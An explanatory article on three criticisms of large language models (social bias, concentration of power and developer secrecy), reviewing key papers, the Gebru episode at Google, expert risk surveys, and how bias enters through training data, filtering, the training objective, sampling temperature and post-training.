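# Bias, Concentrated Power and Secrecy in Large Language Models: The Structural Criticism, Its Evidence and the Policy Responses

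## What are the three criticisms, and where did they come from?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, as do many tools for translation, search, programming and sorting job applications. Since about 2020, critics have argued that these models absorb and spread social biases, that building them strengthens companies and states that already hold power, and that their makers keep them closed to outside scrutiny. The critics tend to make the three arguments together and direct them at how the industry works more than at any one faulty product.

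### What a language model is

The simplest kind of language model is a table of counts. *Stochastic Parrots*, an article by Sánchez García and Gasser in the magazine *Science for the People*, uses the English Bible as an example. Seventy-five different words follow "In the" there, most often "day". To write new text, a program in effect rolls a seventy-five-sided die weighted by those counts. If the die lands on "beginning", the program looks up which words follow "In the beginning", rolls again, and so on.

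Current models replace the table with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters). Training repeatedly makes small changes to those numbers so that the function gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. A network can use far more of the preceding text than a table can. When Sánchez García and Gasser wrote, a network could use about two thousand words and a table about eight, and networks can now use much more. A network can also continue sentences that appear nowhere in its training text.

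Developers train a model in two main stages. The first, pretraining, uses most of the text. It needs no human labelling, because the correct answers are already in the text. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "I like ___ sprouts", where the correct answer is the missing word. Without labelling costs, developers can use as much text as they can find, and most of it is on the web.

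After pretraining, a model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with five more questions. Post-training teaches it to answer. Developers show it example answers, people or other programs rate its attempts, and further training pushes it toward the highly rated ones and toward following written rules, such as those on which requests to refuse. Developers therefore choose both the pretraining text and what counts as a good answer, and either choice can introduce or reduce social bias.

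Few organisations build the largest models. *What's in the Chatterbox* (Okerlund, Klasky and colleagues, 2022) named Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in the United States, and Alibaba and Baidu in China. Anthropic and several more Chinese companies have since joined them.

Most people use a model through a chat product. Businesses often pay for a programming interface, which lets their own software send text to the model and get text back. One early customer, Viable, used OpenAI's GPT-3 this way to summarise customer feedback for other companies. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The type of access affects how closely outsiders can scrutinise a model. A chat user sees one answer at a time, while a customer of the programming interface can run thousands of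 test prompts. Someone who has the weights can examine the model's internal workings, but the weights do not include a list of the texts used to train it.

### The three claims

Stated precisely, the claims are these:

1. Bias: language models learn social biases from their training text and pass them on, so that they describe, serve or judge people differently according to social group.
2. Concentration: the largest models cost so much in computing, data and skilled staff that building them adds to the economic and political power of the few organisations able to pay.
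3. Secrecy: developers withhold so much about how they build their models, how the models work and what their use leads to that outsiders cannot check for harm or hold anyone responsible for it.

Each of these criticisms could be true without the others. A monopolist, for example, could build a fair model and publish everything about it. The three are usually made together, in large part because of one paper and what happened to its authors.

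### Stochastic Parrots and the dispute at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. She was already well known for a study showing that facial recognition was less accurate on women and people of colour (MIT Technology Review, *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, 2020). She then wrote about language models with the linguist Emily Bender and others in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021).

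BERT, a Google model, had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. By 2021, Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes of training text. Bender and colleagues asked what the downsides of this growth were and who bore them. One was financial. They cite an estimate that one way of raising a translation system's score by 0.1 points on the field's standard scale took about $150,000 of computing. They argued that such costs keep people out of the field and determine which languages get good technology. This is an early and fairly mild form of the concentration claim, since it concerns who can take part in research and barely addresses markets or governments.

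Their case on bias rests on the training data. They argued that web text over-represents the views of people who are already dominant, and that nobody can read hundreds of gigabytes of it to check what it contains. They used the term "documentation debt" for the result, a dataset that nobody has documented and that has grown too large to document afterwards. Their remedy was to budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as the budget covers. They said little about secrecy, apart from a footnote observing that GPT-3's training data was not open. The opacity they had in mind extends to developers, who don't know what is in the data either.

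"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its claim that a language model stitches together word forms by probability "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance). Readers supply the meaning themselves and assume that somebody is behind the words. A stereotype in the output can therefore hurt or persuade like a remark from a person, although nobody is accountable for it. Once on the web, it may also end up in the next model's training text. When a model is part of a system that classifies people, its biases can affect decisions without anyone noticing.

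Much of the later debate over the paper has been about whether models understand anything. The bias claim doesn't depend on the answer, because a model that understood every word could still have learned stereotypes from the web.

The paper reports no new experiments. It reviews earlier ones, such as a finding that BERT associated phrases about disability with more negative words. Its claims about the harm that follows when people read such output are mostly predictions. In its most vivid real example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The case shows how much damage fluent but wrong output can do, but it is weaker evidence about bias, and the software was not the kind of model the paper criticises.

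Gebru and her co-authors submitted the paper to a conference in October 2020, and Google asked her to withdraw it (Kahn 2020, *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*). On 2 December she announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said that she had set conditions for staying and had offered to leave if the company did not meet them. The two sides have never agreed on whether she was fired or resigned. Platformer published her email to colleagues and Dean's reply in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition in protest, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to look into the circumstances in an internal email quoted by Columbia Journalism Review.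 In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who appears on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper came out in March.

The episode is real but narrow evidence for the secrecy claim. Google tried to stop its own researchers from publishing criticism of a technology central to its business, but the paper appeared anyway and became far more famous than it would otherwise have been. Google's motives remain in dispute. The episode also concerned what employees may publish, rather than what a company discloses about its models. But it gave critics a single story that combined a paper on bias and cost with a large firm's power and its control over information, and later texts retold it that way. Okerlund and colleagues, for example, cite it as evidence that researchers inside companies are under pressure to give a rosy picture.

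### From one paper to a literature

DeepMind, which Alphabet also owned, began its own survey of the risks in autumn 2020 and finished it the following summer. The resulting paper, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), sorted 21 risks into six areas and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". It marked social stereotypes and unfair discrimination as observed, but increasing inequality only as anticipated.

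The "observed" label covered both measured and extrapolated harms. For representational harm (harm in how a model portrays a group), the paper cited tests in which GPT-3 completed an analogy about "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time and one about "Jewish" with "money" 5% of the time. For allocative harm (a group getting less of something, such as jobs or loans), it extrapolated from other kinds of machine learning, such as an abandoned recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and expected the pattern to recur in language models.

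Concentrated power is not among the 21 risks. The closest entries are unequal access to the benefits of models and widening income inequality. Weidinger and colleagues noted that only a few research groups had access to the raw models, but concluded that those groups carry most of the responsibility for reducing harm. A critic would ask why so few people hold that responsibility. Weidinger and colleagues described opacity as something that makes other harms worse, because a person whom a system treats unfairly cannot get a reason and so cannot easily seek redress. They meant mainly the technical difficulty of explaining a neural network's output, which would remain even if companies published everything.

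The Stanford report, by Bommasani and more than a hundred others, makes all three claims and supplied much of the later vocabulary. It introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It observed that by 2021 almost all leading language systems were adapted from a handful of such models. The report calls this homogenisation and uses it to link bias to concentration. If many employers or agencies adapt the same model, they all inherit its flaws, and a person it misjudges may be refused everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues added that none of this is inevitable, and that nobody yet knew how far similar training data leads to uniform failures.

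The report's claim about concentrated power is more conditional than its reputation suggests. "If scale does turn out to be critical to success", technology giants, well-funded start-ups and governments will have the advantage, and the market might come to resemble weapons or chip manufacturing. The economics chapter also allows for decentralisation, with the outcome depending on the choices of companies and policymakers. The report supports its claim about secrecy with facts. Publishing code and data had become normal in the field, but OpenAI then withheld GPT-2's training data and offered GPT-3 only through a programming interface, to a limited pool of users. Apart from such facts, the report's discussion of the three criticisms consists of survey and argument.

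Okerlund and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, also made all three claims and turned them into predictions. Few people had knowingly used a language model in April 2022, so effects on society were hard to measure. The researchers instead used what they call analogical case studies, which examine what happened with similar technologies in the past. One case is the spirometer, a device that measures lung function. It is built on the assumption that Black people naturally have weaker lungs, which makes it harder for Black patients to get treatment. The researchers reasoned that a model summarising medical papers based on similar assumptions would repeat the same bad advice. They also inferred that developers would deflect blame for errors, as Boeing did when it blamed the pilots after the first crash of a 737 MAX.

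This kind of analogy shows that an outcome has a precedent and a plausible cause, but not how likely it is. The conclusion also depends heavily on who chooses the cases. A team that started from the personal computer might have predicted wider access to expertise, a possibility the Michigan team raises but judges unlikely.

Okerlund and colleagues forecast that language models would "place still more power in the hands of tech giants", in the words of the University of Michigan's *New language-learning algorithms risk reinforcing inequalities, social fragmentation, per U-M study* (2022). Their report's table of four influential models is somewhat at odds with this forecast, because it lists all but GPT-3 as free for anyone to use and adapt. They argued, however, that the open projects depended on the same investors and suppliers as everyone else. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, trained its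 models on computing power donated by a cloud company. On secrecy, they noted that developers had no duty to disclose how accurate their models were, and that companies generally kept quiet about their training text.

### What has dated

All four texts deal mainly with models released between 2018 and 2021, most of which had little or no training after pretraining. The 23% figure for "Muslim" and "terrorist" comes from a version of GPT-3 without the heavy post-training now usual for assistants, so it cannot be used as a measure of current models. Okerlund and colleagues wrote that most language models were not available to the public for general use seven months before ChatGPT opened to the public.

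Some of the forecasts were wrong. The Michigan report predicted poor translation even between English and Chinese, which current models handle well. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in social attitudes. Developers now replace their main models several times a year, and many assistants can search the web, although the newer training text isn't necessarily more balanced. The law has also changed. In 2022 Okerlund and colleagues found no law anywhere that dealt specifically with language models, and the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, then a proposal, has since become law.

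## What does it mean to call these harms structural?

Critics often call all three harms structural. A structural harm comes from the way institutions, markets and technology interact, and it can happen even when nobody intends it or makes a mistake. The idea is older than language models. One version comes from political philosophy, and AI risk researchers later developed another.

### Structural injustice

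The philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the best-known account of structural injustice, most fully in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother of two who has to move out because a developer has bought her building. The only suitable flat she can afford is a long drive from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. The new landlord then asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. Everyone she deals with acts lawfully, and most are decent to her, but she and her children may still end up homeless.

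Young considers this an injustice because ordinary social processes put a large group of people under systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others more opportunities. It would be bad luck if only Sandy were at risk, and an ordinary wrong if one cruel landlord had caused her trouble.

Sandy's case doesn't fit the usual way of assigning responsibility, which is to find whoever caused the harm and hold them liable. Young proposed that everyone whose actions keep the process going shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. People with more power over the process, or who gain more from it, should do more. For a biased language model, the developer, the cloud company, the employer who buys the product and even the casual user would all have some responsibility, though the developer would have far more than the user.

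Young also held that this kind of responsibility concerns future action and carries no blame for the past. Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the book's foreword, thought this was too lenient. She argued that someone who should have helped to change an unjust arrangement, and for years did not, is to blame for that failure. Her objection applies to AI companies too, since a company can easily accept a vague shared responsibility.

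### Misuse, accident and structure

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who worked on AI policy, reached a similar idea by looking at how people classified AI risks. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an article for Lawfare, they observed that people usually sorted these risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, so they added structure, meaning the conditions that made that step likely.

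One of their examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking, partly because a jerky ride would make the car look bad. Pressure to impress had shaped a safety decision months before what looks like a plain accident, and a better sensor would not have removed that pressure.

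The technology can also influence its surroundings. For example, if AI makes a country's nuclear missiles easier to find, its rivals may be more tempted to strike first, even though nobody has misused the AI and no system has failed.

Young's account is about injustice, so it requires that some people lose while others gain, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe's is about causes and also covers outcomes that are bad for everyone, such as a war nobody wanted. Critics who call a model's bias structural usually mean something like Young's account, while the argument that competition makes companies secretive is closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. Both accounts imply that replacing the person or company at the last step before the harm would probably not prevent it.

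### What bias research left out

*The Problem With Bias* (2017), by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues, introduced the distinction between allocative harm (fewer jobs or loans, say) and representational harm (stereotypes, insults or omission). Allocative harm is easier to count. When a model repeatedly writes stories in which the surgeon is a man and the nurse is a woman, any damage comes slowly through what readers come to expect, and those expectations may later affect who gets hired.

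*Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, examined how well researchers handled such distinctions. It reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that their reasons for the work were often vague or inconsistent. Many papers called a behaviour biased without explaining why it was harmful, or to whom. Their methods often didn't match their motives. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

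Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to draw on work outside computer science about language and social hierarchy, to state explicitly who is harmed and how, and to study how language technology affects people's lives by working with the communities concerned. Their survey is evidence about the quality of the research, not about how biased the models were, and a paper with a muddled introduction may still contain a sound measurement. But given what the survey found, a low score on a bias test from those years may be weak evidence that anyone was better off.

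In the same summer, Pratyusha Kalluri, then at Stanford, published a short essay in *Nature* with its proposal in the title, *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power* (2020). Facial recognition is the clearest example. A system that works equally well on every face is fairer by the usual measure, but an oppressive police force can do more harm with it than with a faulty one. Shifts in power are hard to assess, however, because power has no agreed unit and one product can shift it in several directions. A free translation tool may help a migrant argue with a landlord while making both more dependent on the company that runs it.

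In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Renee Shelby and colleagues, several of them at Google, tried to classify the harms studied across the whole field. They drew five kinds from 172 papers: representational harm, allocative harm, worse service for some groups, harm between people (such as stalking or abuse that technology makes easier), and harm to social systems, including politics, culture and the environment.

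The list sorts harms by what happens to people, whereas "structural" describes why it happens, so no kind on the list, including the last, is structural by definition. A lost job is an allocative harm whether it resulted from one engineer's carelessness or from the way a whole industry works. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025), a review of 200 papers, similarly lists misuse separately from "societal and systemic harms" but puts biased high-stakes decisions under a further heading for applications. A single case could therefore appear in several places.

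### A CV-screening model, described three ways

Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people apply for jobs at a company, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. A language model reads their CVs and recommends 20% of group A for interview but only 12% of group B.

One description is that the product is defective. Perhaps the model marks down gaps in employment, which are more common in group B and irrelevant to the job. The vendor is then responsible and should correct the model and test it again. The remedy has worked when the two rates match.

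Another possibility is that the employer misused the product. It may have told the model to prefer people who resemble its current staff, or noticed the gap and kept using the product. In that case, retraining the model achieves little, because the employer can write another instruction. The remedy is a penalty for the employer and compensation for the people it turned away.

For the structural description, suppose instead that the vendor ran the usual tests and the employer bought the product in good faith. Ten employers in the area do the same, and all ten products use the same underlying model. If the ten employers screened the same applicants independently at these rates, about 28% of group B and 11% of group A would get no interview anywhere. If all ten products gave identical results, the figures would be 88% and 80%. Many more people from both groups would then be shut out completely,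 although the gap between the groups would narrow from 17 percentage points to 8. A test that measures only one employer's gap would miss this. Real results would fall somewhere between the two extremes, but the example shows why Bommasani and colleagues worried about many organisations adapting one model.

No single company can do much about that result. Each employer saves money by buying the popular service. A vendor that tested more carefully would bear the cost alone, and buyers couldn't easily tell that it had. Applicants don't know which model rejected them. Remedies therefore have to change conditions for everyone, for example through independent testing before sale, a duty to tell applicants how employers screened them, or support for a wider range of suppliers.

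Specialists disagree about who is responsible in such cases. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) includes anonymous comments from experts on AI discrimination. One compared a general-purpose model to a knife and argued that users should bear more responsibility than the manufacturer. Another argued that developers often switch on the bias checks their cloud provider sells and trust them to work, which makes the provider highly responsible too. The panel as a whole gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments and regulators. Saeri and colleagues also warned that when many actors share responsibility, it can end up with none of them, which is close to Nussbaum's worry about Young.

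People may also see different risks in the same problem, depending on their position. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that discovers racial bias in its screening software. Policymakers may see a threat to people's rights, while the company may think first of its reputation.

More than one description can be true of the same case, and each needs different evidence. The employer's instructions can reveal misuse, and a retest can reveal a defect, but a structural explanation needs comparisons across employers and vendors. Such an explanation also shouldn't excuse an employer who saw the gap and did nothing.

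### Present harms and catastrophic risks

People who accept that AI can cause structural harm still disagree about which harms deserve attention first. In May 2023, many prominent researchers signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, mostly at the Alan Turing Institute, objected to the influence of such warnings. They argued that the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's AI discussions had focused on speculative disasters and narrow technical ideas of safety, which drew attention away from harms marginalised people already face.

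To make those harms more visible, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, affecting individuals, society or the living world. A substantial part of this literature concerned bias and discrimination, while few papers focused mainly on opacity or dependence on one supplier. The count reflects what academics had chosen to study by 2023, not how common or serious each harm is, but it does mean that the bias claim began with far more research behind it than the secrecy claim.

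Those who put catastrophic risks first answer that some harms can't be undone, so society has to prevent them before there are any cases to count, and that even a low probability justifies great effort if the loss would be large enough. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues called the research behind claims of extinction "scant and broadly disputed". That judgment is out of date for some other dangers that people class as catastrophic. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the Saeri study, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* (2026) that coding and hacking were among the areas where AI was improving fastest.

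Part of the dispute is about whether attention to AI's existential risks reduces attention to its present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). People who read about existential risk remained just as concerned about present harms, and worried more about them than about existential risk. However, the experiments measured public opinion, while the complaint is mainly about summits, funding and regulators, where time and money are limited.

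Saeri and colleagues offer the most detailed comparison of the two sets of risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then may revise their own. Of the 272 experts they recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks over a five-year horizon, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

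Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, averaging 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the difference in rank matters little. When all 272 experts could name up to three main concerns from the full list, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Discrimination and lack of transparency were outside the top five on both measures.

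The panel's ratings do not show that it endorsed one of the three criticisms and dismissed the other two. On the study's scale, "widespread to institutionalized discrimination" counts as level 3, and discrimination reaches level 5 only as systemic oppression across the world. One expert expected biased systems to cause systemic discrimination against millions of people, yet put 70 points on level 3 and 30 on level 4. The resulting average of 3.3 is below every risk in the top five. The study also listed unequal performance between groups and unfair discrimination as separate items.

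The transparency item had a different problem. It covered the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions, and didn't mention companies that refuse to publish their training data. One expert gave it a low score because its bad effects would already count under other risks. Its rank is therefore very weak evidence for or against the secrecy claim.

The high ranking for power centralisation also calls for some caution. The item combined concentrated power with unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Experts gave it an 18% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but a financial loss above $100 billion was enough to count as one. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and earlier research has found that specialists give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk take concentrated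 power seriously, but it can't establish how likely the harm is.

The experts' estimates assuming practical safeguards are more useful for the structural argument. With safeguards, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%, but the chance from power centralisation fell only from 18% to 11%. In their comments, the experts blamed economies of scale in computing, advantages that build on themselves, and the links between commercial and political power. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, suggests that such problems may need competition policy and labour protections as well as guardrails on models.

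Concentrated power also concerns people on both sides of the dispute. Critics of present harms have complained about powerful technology companies since 2020, and some people who worry about catastrophe fear that a small group could use AI to seize control of a state.

### Can a structural claim be wrong?

The main objection to structural claims is that they can be stretched to fit any result, in which case no result is evidence for them. A critic can blame the structure when a model repeats stereotypes, and call it public relations when the developer removes them. The critic can treat high prices as evidence of market power, and low prices as evidence that a dominant company is driving out its rivals. A company that publishes nothing can be called secretive, and one that publishes a long report can be accused of burying the important facts in it.

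This is a fair criticism of much of the writing, though not of the idea itself, and it overlaps with Blodgett and colleagues' complaint about vague motives. A structural claim implies that harms should follow a pattern across companies and over time, and that the pattern should persist when a manager or supplier changes, both of which researchers can check.

| Claim | What to expect if the harm is structural | What would count against it |
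| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | Models from different companies disadvantage the same groups, mostly ones that already fare worse. After a fix, gaps return in forms that developers don't test for. | The direction of the gaps varies from model to model, or one developer's fix also holds up in new tests. |
| Concentration | The same few companies stay ahead even as the cost of matching older models falls. Newcomers depend on them for chips, cloud computing or money. | Independent newcomers reach the front, customers switch easily and profits shrink. |
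| Secrecy | Companies disclose less as their models become more valuable, whatever they promised earlier, and disclose more mainly when laws or large customers demand it. | Leading companies publish more without pressure, or withhold only details that would help an attacker. |

Hiring audits have found gaps in both directions, which is some evidence against the simplest form of the bias prediction. Even a consistent pattern could have a less structural explanation, because models from different companies learn from much of the same web text and may share a fault that better data would fix. To support the structural claim, researchers would also have to show that developers lack a reason to find and fix such faults, for instance because the people harmed aren't the customers.

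Concentration and secrecy may also have explanations that are not structural. A new industry may have few companies because it is new, so market shares at one moment are weaker evidence of a structural problem than market shares over ten years. Companies may keep information secret for safety, but a company with only that motive would withhold dangerous technical details and still list the ordinary sources of its training text.

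Changes in the rules offer a stronger test than any of these patterns alone. If a law required every developer to disclose its training sources, and companies that had refused for years all complied without losing ground to one another, that would suggest competition had kept them from disclosing. If outsiders still couldn't detect or correct any more harm than before, secrecy would have been a smaller part of the problem than the critics thought.

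## How do social biases get into a language model?

If bias in language models is structural, models from different companies should share it. One plausible reason they would is that they learn from much of the same text. Bias can enter when people write that text, when developers select it, and during pretraining and post-training. Researchers can trace bias through all these stages only where a developer publishes the training data, so the best evidence comes from a few open models rather than the most widely used ones.

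### Who writes the text

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 67% of Reddit users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Moderation can narrow the range of writers further. Twitter, for example, sometimes suspended people who had received death threats and left the senders' accounts up. Crawlers, the programs that collect pages by following links, are also less likely to find sites with few incoming links, and Bender and colleagues give the example of older people who blogged about age discrimination on such sites.

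Young men may have chosen the links on Reddit, but other people wrote most of the pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. About 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post were at the top of the list. Professional journalists therefore wrote a large share of the text, and journalism has its own imbalances.

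The geographic origin of the training text also matters. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited C4, a large collection of text used to train Google's Switch-C and several other models. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages sampled. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. These figures are rough because a site's server may be in a different country from its author.

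In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) measured gender imbalance in Dolma, the published training corpus of the open model OLMo, by searching for sentences that mention any of 220 occupations. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women's share of these mentions was smaller than their share of the actual jobs in the United States, so the training text itself exaggerates a real imbalance.

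### What developers filter out

Raw web text contains a great deal of pornography, spam and repeated boilerplate, so developers have to filter it. The C4 dataset excludes every page that contained any of about 400 banned words, most of them about sex. The list was originally compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. It includes words such as "twink" that gay people use among themselves, so the filter also removed pages where they used such a word even once.

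Dodge and colleagues recovered the discarded pages and sorted a sample of 100,000 by topic. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. In a small sample that the researchers read themselves, 22% of the discarded pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

They also used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to estimate the dialect of each page. The banned-word filter removed 42% of the pages labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English.

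These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the classifier was trained on tweets and makes many mistakes on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier and then had native speakers of African American English check more than 1,000 of the texts it picked out. Even among the texts classified with the highest confidence, the readers found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

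The dialect would be rare in C4 even without the filter for banned words. By the classifier's count, it made up 0.11% of pages without that filter and 0.07% with it. In the 12 open corpora that Deas and colleagues examined, the share ranged from 0.0009%, in a corpus limited to educational text, to 0.18%. The readers thought that about half of the dialect text in C4 probably didn't come from native speakers. Some came from companies' social media accounts. A model trained on such text may learn an imitation of the dialect.

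Developers now rely more on quality filters, which score each page and keep the highest-scoring ones. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from random web pages, and favoured pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas, got higher scores.

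Each factor had a modest effect. Schools in areas with house prices twice as high scored one percentage point higher on average, and all the factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered far more. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter's more serious flaw is that it gave reliable and unreliable news sites the same range of scores, so it excluded some people's writing without selecting for accuracy.

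Newer filters often select pages for educational value. A language model grades a sample of pages, and a smaller program is trained to reproduce its grades, so the judgment of quality now comes partly from an earlier model. Style still affects the scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had another model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Average scores rose under all three filters they tested, and between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted.

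Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White mainstream English. But their readers also found that C4's banned-word list had removed many texts that reinforce stereotypes. Dropping the filter would let in more of the dialect but also more insults, so the bias against the dialect doesn't by itself mean that developers should stop filtering.

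### What the training objective does

Pretraining pushes a model to give a high probability to the word that actually came next. The measure of error, called the loss, is

loss = −log(p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual word. If p is 1, the loss is zero, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible.

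Suppose that 80% of the sentences in the training text that begin "the nurse said" continue with "she", and the other 20% with "he". If the model gives "she" a probability of q, its average loss is

−0.8 log(q) − 0.2 log(1 − q).

With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.69 when q is 0.5, 0.50 when q is 0.8 and 0.64 when q is 0.95. The minimum is at exactly 0.8, so a model that ignored or exaggerated the pattern would do worse. The objective therefore rewards reproducing the text's patterns accurately and has no term for whether they are fair or true.

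The program that uses these probabilities to write text can then exaggerate the differences between them. Whoever runs the model can set a temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 it squares them, so a probability of 0.8 against 0.2 becomes 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

| How the program picks the word | Share of "she" |
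| --- | --- |
| Temperature 2 | 67% |
| Temperature 1 | 80% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 94% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% |

At temperature 1 the model reproduces the pattern in its training text, and at lower temperatures it amplifies that pattern, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Developers may choose a low temperature for the ordinary reason that it makes answers more consistent. But a translation program that always picks the likelier pronoun when it has to choose one will refer to every male nurse as "she".

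A model that only reproduces the biases in its training text can also do harm. If women make up a smaller share of engineers in the text than in real life, a model that copies the text perfectly will still understate their share. A story generator that matched the workforce exactly would repeat whatever segregation exists there. Whether a model "amplifies" bias depends on whether it is compared with its training text, the world or an equal split, and studies differ in which comparison they use.

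Real models follow the example only in part. Thaler and colleagues generated more than three million short texts about the 220 occupations with three versions of OLMo. In the version with pretraining alone, the share of women in each occupation closely tracked the share in Dolma but was slightly lower overall, which is a small amplification. Changing the temperature from 1 to 0.7 made little difference, whereas in the nurse example it would raise "she" from 80% to 88%. One likely reason is that a lower temperature makes female-leaning jobs more female and male-leaning jobs more male, so the two changes partly cancel in the average. Temperature also cannot explain amplification that is already present at temperature 1. A network only approximates the frequencies in its training text, and for a job that rarely appears there, it may default to the more common pronoun.

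Dodge and colleagues gave 294,000 questions, each forcing a choice between two ethnic groups, to a model trained on C4. The model linked "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones more often than it did most groups. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". As Dodge and colleagues acknowledge, this is a correlation and doesn't prove that the text caused the model's bias. Establishing the cause would require training the same model again on altered text, which is expensive.

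### What post-training changes

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Post-training then changes its behaviour in several ways, each of which can reduce or add bias.

The people who rate a model's answers have implicit biases, and the essay *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that the model learns these along with the raters' other preferences. Written principles make the standard for judging answers explicit, but they help mainly with the groups and situations their writers thought of. Training a model to refuse certain requests may leave its associations unchanged when it does answer.

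Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. This can add examples that the web lacks, but it can also make an earlier distortion worse. In the nurse example, the odds of "she" over "he" start at 4 to 1. A model running at temperature 0.5 writes text with odds of 16 to 1. If a second model learns from that text alone and runs at the same temperature, the odds become 256 to 1. This is an extreme case, because developers normally mix in human writing and filter the results.

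The process is easiest to see in OLMo 3, a newer open model whose developer published a copy after each stage of training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had each copy write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 3.14 times after training on tasks that a computer can check. If the base model wrote about women half the time, the last copy would do so about 76% of the time.

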